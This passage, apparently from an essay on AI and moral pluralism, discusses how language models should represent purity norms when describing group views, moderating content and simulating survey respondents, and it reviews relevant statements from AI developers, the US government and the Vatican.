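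### Describing a group's views

A student who asks what Nigerians think about sex before marriage wants a fact, so the weight the model itself gives to purity should not affect its answer. If the answer is wrong, the right correction is to make it more accurate. *Moral Stereotyping in Large Language Models* found that models' errors on purity mostly ran in one direction, which makes them easier to correct with survey data than random errors.

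When students ask what Nigerians think of premarital sex, the model should report roughly what share of people hold each view and how good the survey was. If it instead answered each time as a randomly chosen Nigerian, its answers would reflect the population's distribution overall, but one student would learn that Nigerians approve and another that they disapprove.

An average alone would also mislead the student. Nigeria's purity average is 1.29 points above Ireland's, a large difference. If scores in both countries follow bell curves with the survey's standard deviations (0.77 and 0.93), a randomly chosen Irish person would still score higher than a randomly chosen Nigerian about one time in seven.

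Questions about doctrine need different treatment. Catholic teaching on contraception does not depend on how many Catholics follow it, so an answer should state the teaching accurately and, if relevant, add that many Catholics disagree with it. A model that softened the doctrine to match opinion polls would misstate both the doctrine and what Catholics believe.

### Moderating content

When a model decides whether a post stays up, its decision affects the writer and every possible reader. It can't adapt the decision to each person, because a cartoon of a prophet is either on the site or not. Matching the distribution of people's views would be worse. If 30% of people want the cartoon removed, a model that removed such cartoons 30% of the time would treat identical posts differently for no reason. Sorensen and colleagues themselves note that this randomness is undesirable where a model's behaviour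 needs tight control.

Moderation is also where purity norms conflict most directly with other people's rights. A post that one user considers sacrilege may be another user's criticism of a religion she has left, and a model that gave purity as much weight as the average person in a devout country does could silence her. This is a strong reason for a large general platform not to remove posts merely because they violate purity norms.

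Steering makes more sense for communities than for individual readers. A forum for Orthodox Jewish parents can have a rule against immodest pictures, and a model moderating the forum should apply that rule as the members understand it, even if the pictures would be harmless elsewhere. Members can leave, and the rule doesn't restrict anyone outside the forum.

A general platform can also give purity weight without removing anything. The model could label posts that show desecration or explicit sex and let readers choose to hide them. It only has to recognize what would offend a believer. Showing a range of views is useful earlier, while the platform is still writing its rules. Sorensen and colleagues propose "jury-pluralistic" benchmarks, which model different people's ratings separately instead of averaging them. A platform could use a modeled jury to see which groups a proposed rule would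 offend, then decide openly whether the offence justifies a ban.

### Standing in for survey respondents

A model that stands in for survey respondents has to match the population's whole distribution. GPT-4o mini's purity scores varied much less than South Africans' scores did, although its average was only 0.05 lower. Across Aksoy's 100 runs in English, its scores had a standard deviation of 0.15, compared with 0.94 among South Africans. Nearly all its runs would fall between 3.05 and 3.65, a range that would include only about a quarter of the South Africans.

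Sorensen and colleagues recommend comparing distributions for this reason. One of the measures they list is the Wasserstein distance, and one version of it has a simple form when both distributions are bell curves:

W₂ = √[(μ_M − μ_H)² + (σ_M − σ_H)²]

Here μ is an average, σ is a standard deviation, and M and H stand for the model and the human population. The distance is 0.79 for South Africa, 0.77 for Nigeria and 1.15 for Ireland. GPT-4o mini's average is much closer to the South African average than to the Nigerian one, but the two distances are nearly equal because Nigerians differ less among themselves. These runs used no personas, and simulating many different South Africans would probably widen the spread of the model's answers. Münker used national personas and still advises researchers to check simulated populations against human data before relying on them.

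Münker describes the paper's figures as average absolute differences between model and human answers, but the one for Llama playing Japanese respondents is 4.335, and two answers on a scale from 1 to 5 can't differ by more than 4. The figures may be sums over several foundations. Readers can still use them to rank the models, but not to work out how many points a typical answer was off.

Post-training may make the problem worse. Sorensen and colleagues report early evidence that standard alignment methods reduce distributional pluralism, and *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* notes that base models partly reflect the spread of opinion in their training text. Companies have good reasons to train assistants to be consistent, but a consistent assistant is poor at reproducing the range of opinion in a population. A researcher who needs South African opinion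 might do better to start from a base model, train it on survey answers, and test it on questions left out of the training data.

### What developers, governments and religious bodies have said

Anthropic released a constitution for its Claude models in January 2026. The company uses it at several stages of training, and Claude draws on it to write some of the training data. In it, Anthropic asks Claude to help people on their own terms and to be wary of reducing the world's diversity. On questions where informed people disagree because their values differ, such as the ethics of abortion, Claude should by default give balanced information and not volunteer an opinion. Anthropic adds that this does not excuse false balance where the evidence is clear.

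The constitution relies on judgement more than on fixed rules, so it matters a great deal whose judgement shaped it. *‘I Don’t Think Morality Is Objective’* (Sibarium, 2026), published in the conservative American outlet the *Washington Free Beacon*, critically examines the company's ethicists. The moral views of a company's staff don't show how its model treats religious users, but it is fair for people whose views few of the staff may share to examine them.

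OpenAI describes how its models should behave in a public document called the Model Spec. In the 2025 versions, it tells them to pursue no agenda of their own, to take an objective point of view by default, and to describe the main positions on a contested question fairly. It does not require them to be neutral about clear violations of human rights.

Neither company sets a weight for purity, and a model could follow either document with almost any questionnaire score. The MFQ-2 has a model rate how well a statement about virginity describes it, and these rules discourage models from volunteering that kind of opinion. A better test of compliance would check what a model includes in answers that are meant to be balanced. If a user asks about embryo research and the model lists cost, consent and medical risk but omits the belief that embryos are sacred, it has underweighted purity without expressing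 any opinion.

President Trump's executive order of July 2025, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, requires models bought by the United States government to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan or ideological judgements into a model's answers, unless the user prompts those judgements or can readily see them. In December 2025 the White House budget office told agencies to write the requirements into their contracts. Since the order concerns deliberate choices, a low purity score that nobody intended would probably not breach it. The order does not name a population whose average counts as neutral, and the figures for Ireland and Nigeria show how much that choice would matter. Adapting to a user who asks for religious advice seems compatible with the order, because the user has prompted the judgement.

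Religious bodies have said more about AI in general than about how models should weigh purity. In *Antiqua et nova*, a note of January 2025, the Vatican holds that only a human being is truly a moral agent. On that view, a model should help believers exercise their own consciences, and its score on a moral questionnaire matters less than whether it explains their tradition accurately. Anthropic has also consulted scholars of religion and philosophy about the ethics of AI, according to Patrika's *बंद कमरों में AI की “आत्मा” पर मंथन* (2026), a Hindi news report from October. Such scholars can correct a model's mistakes about what a purity rule requires, but a scholar of Islamic law can't decide for every Muslim user how much the rule should count in a particular decision.
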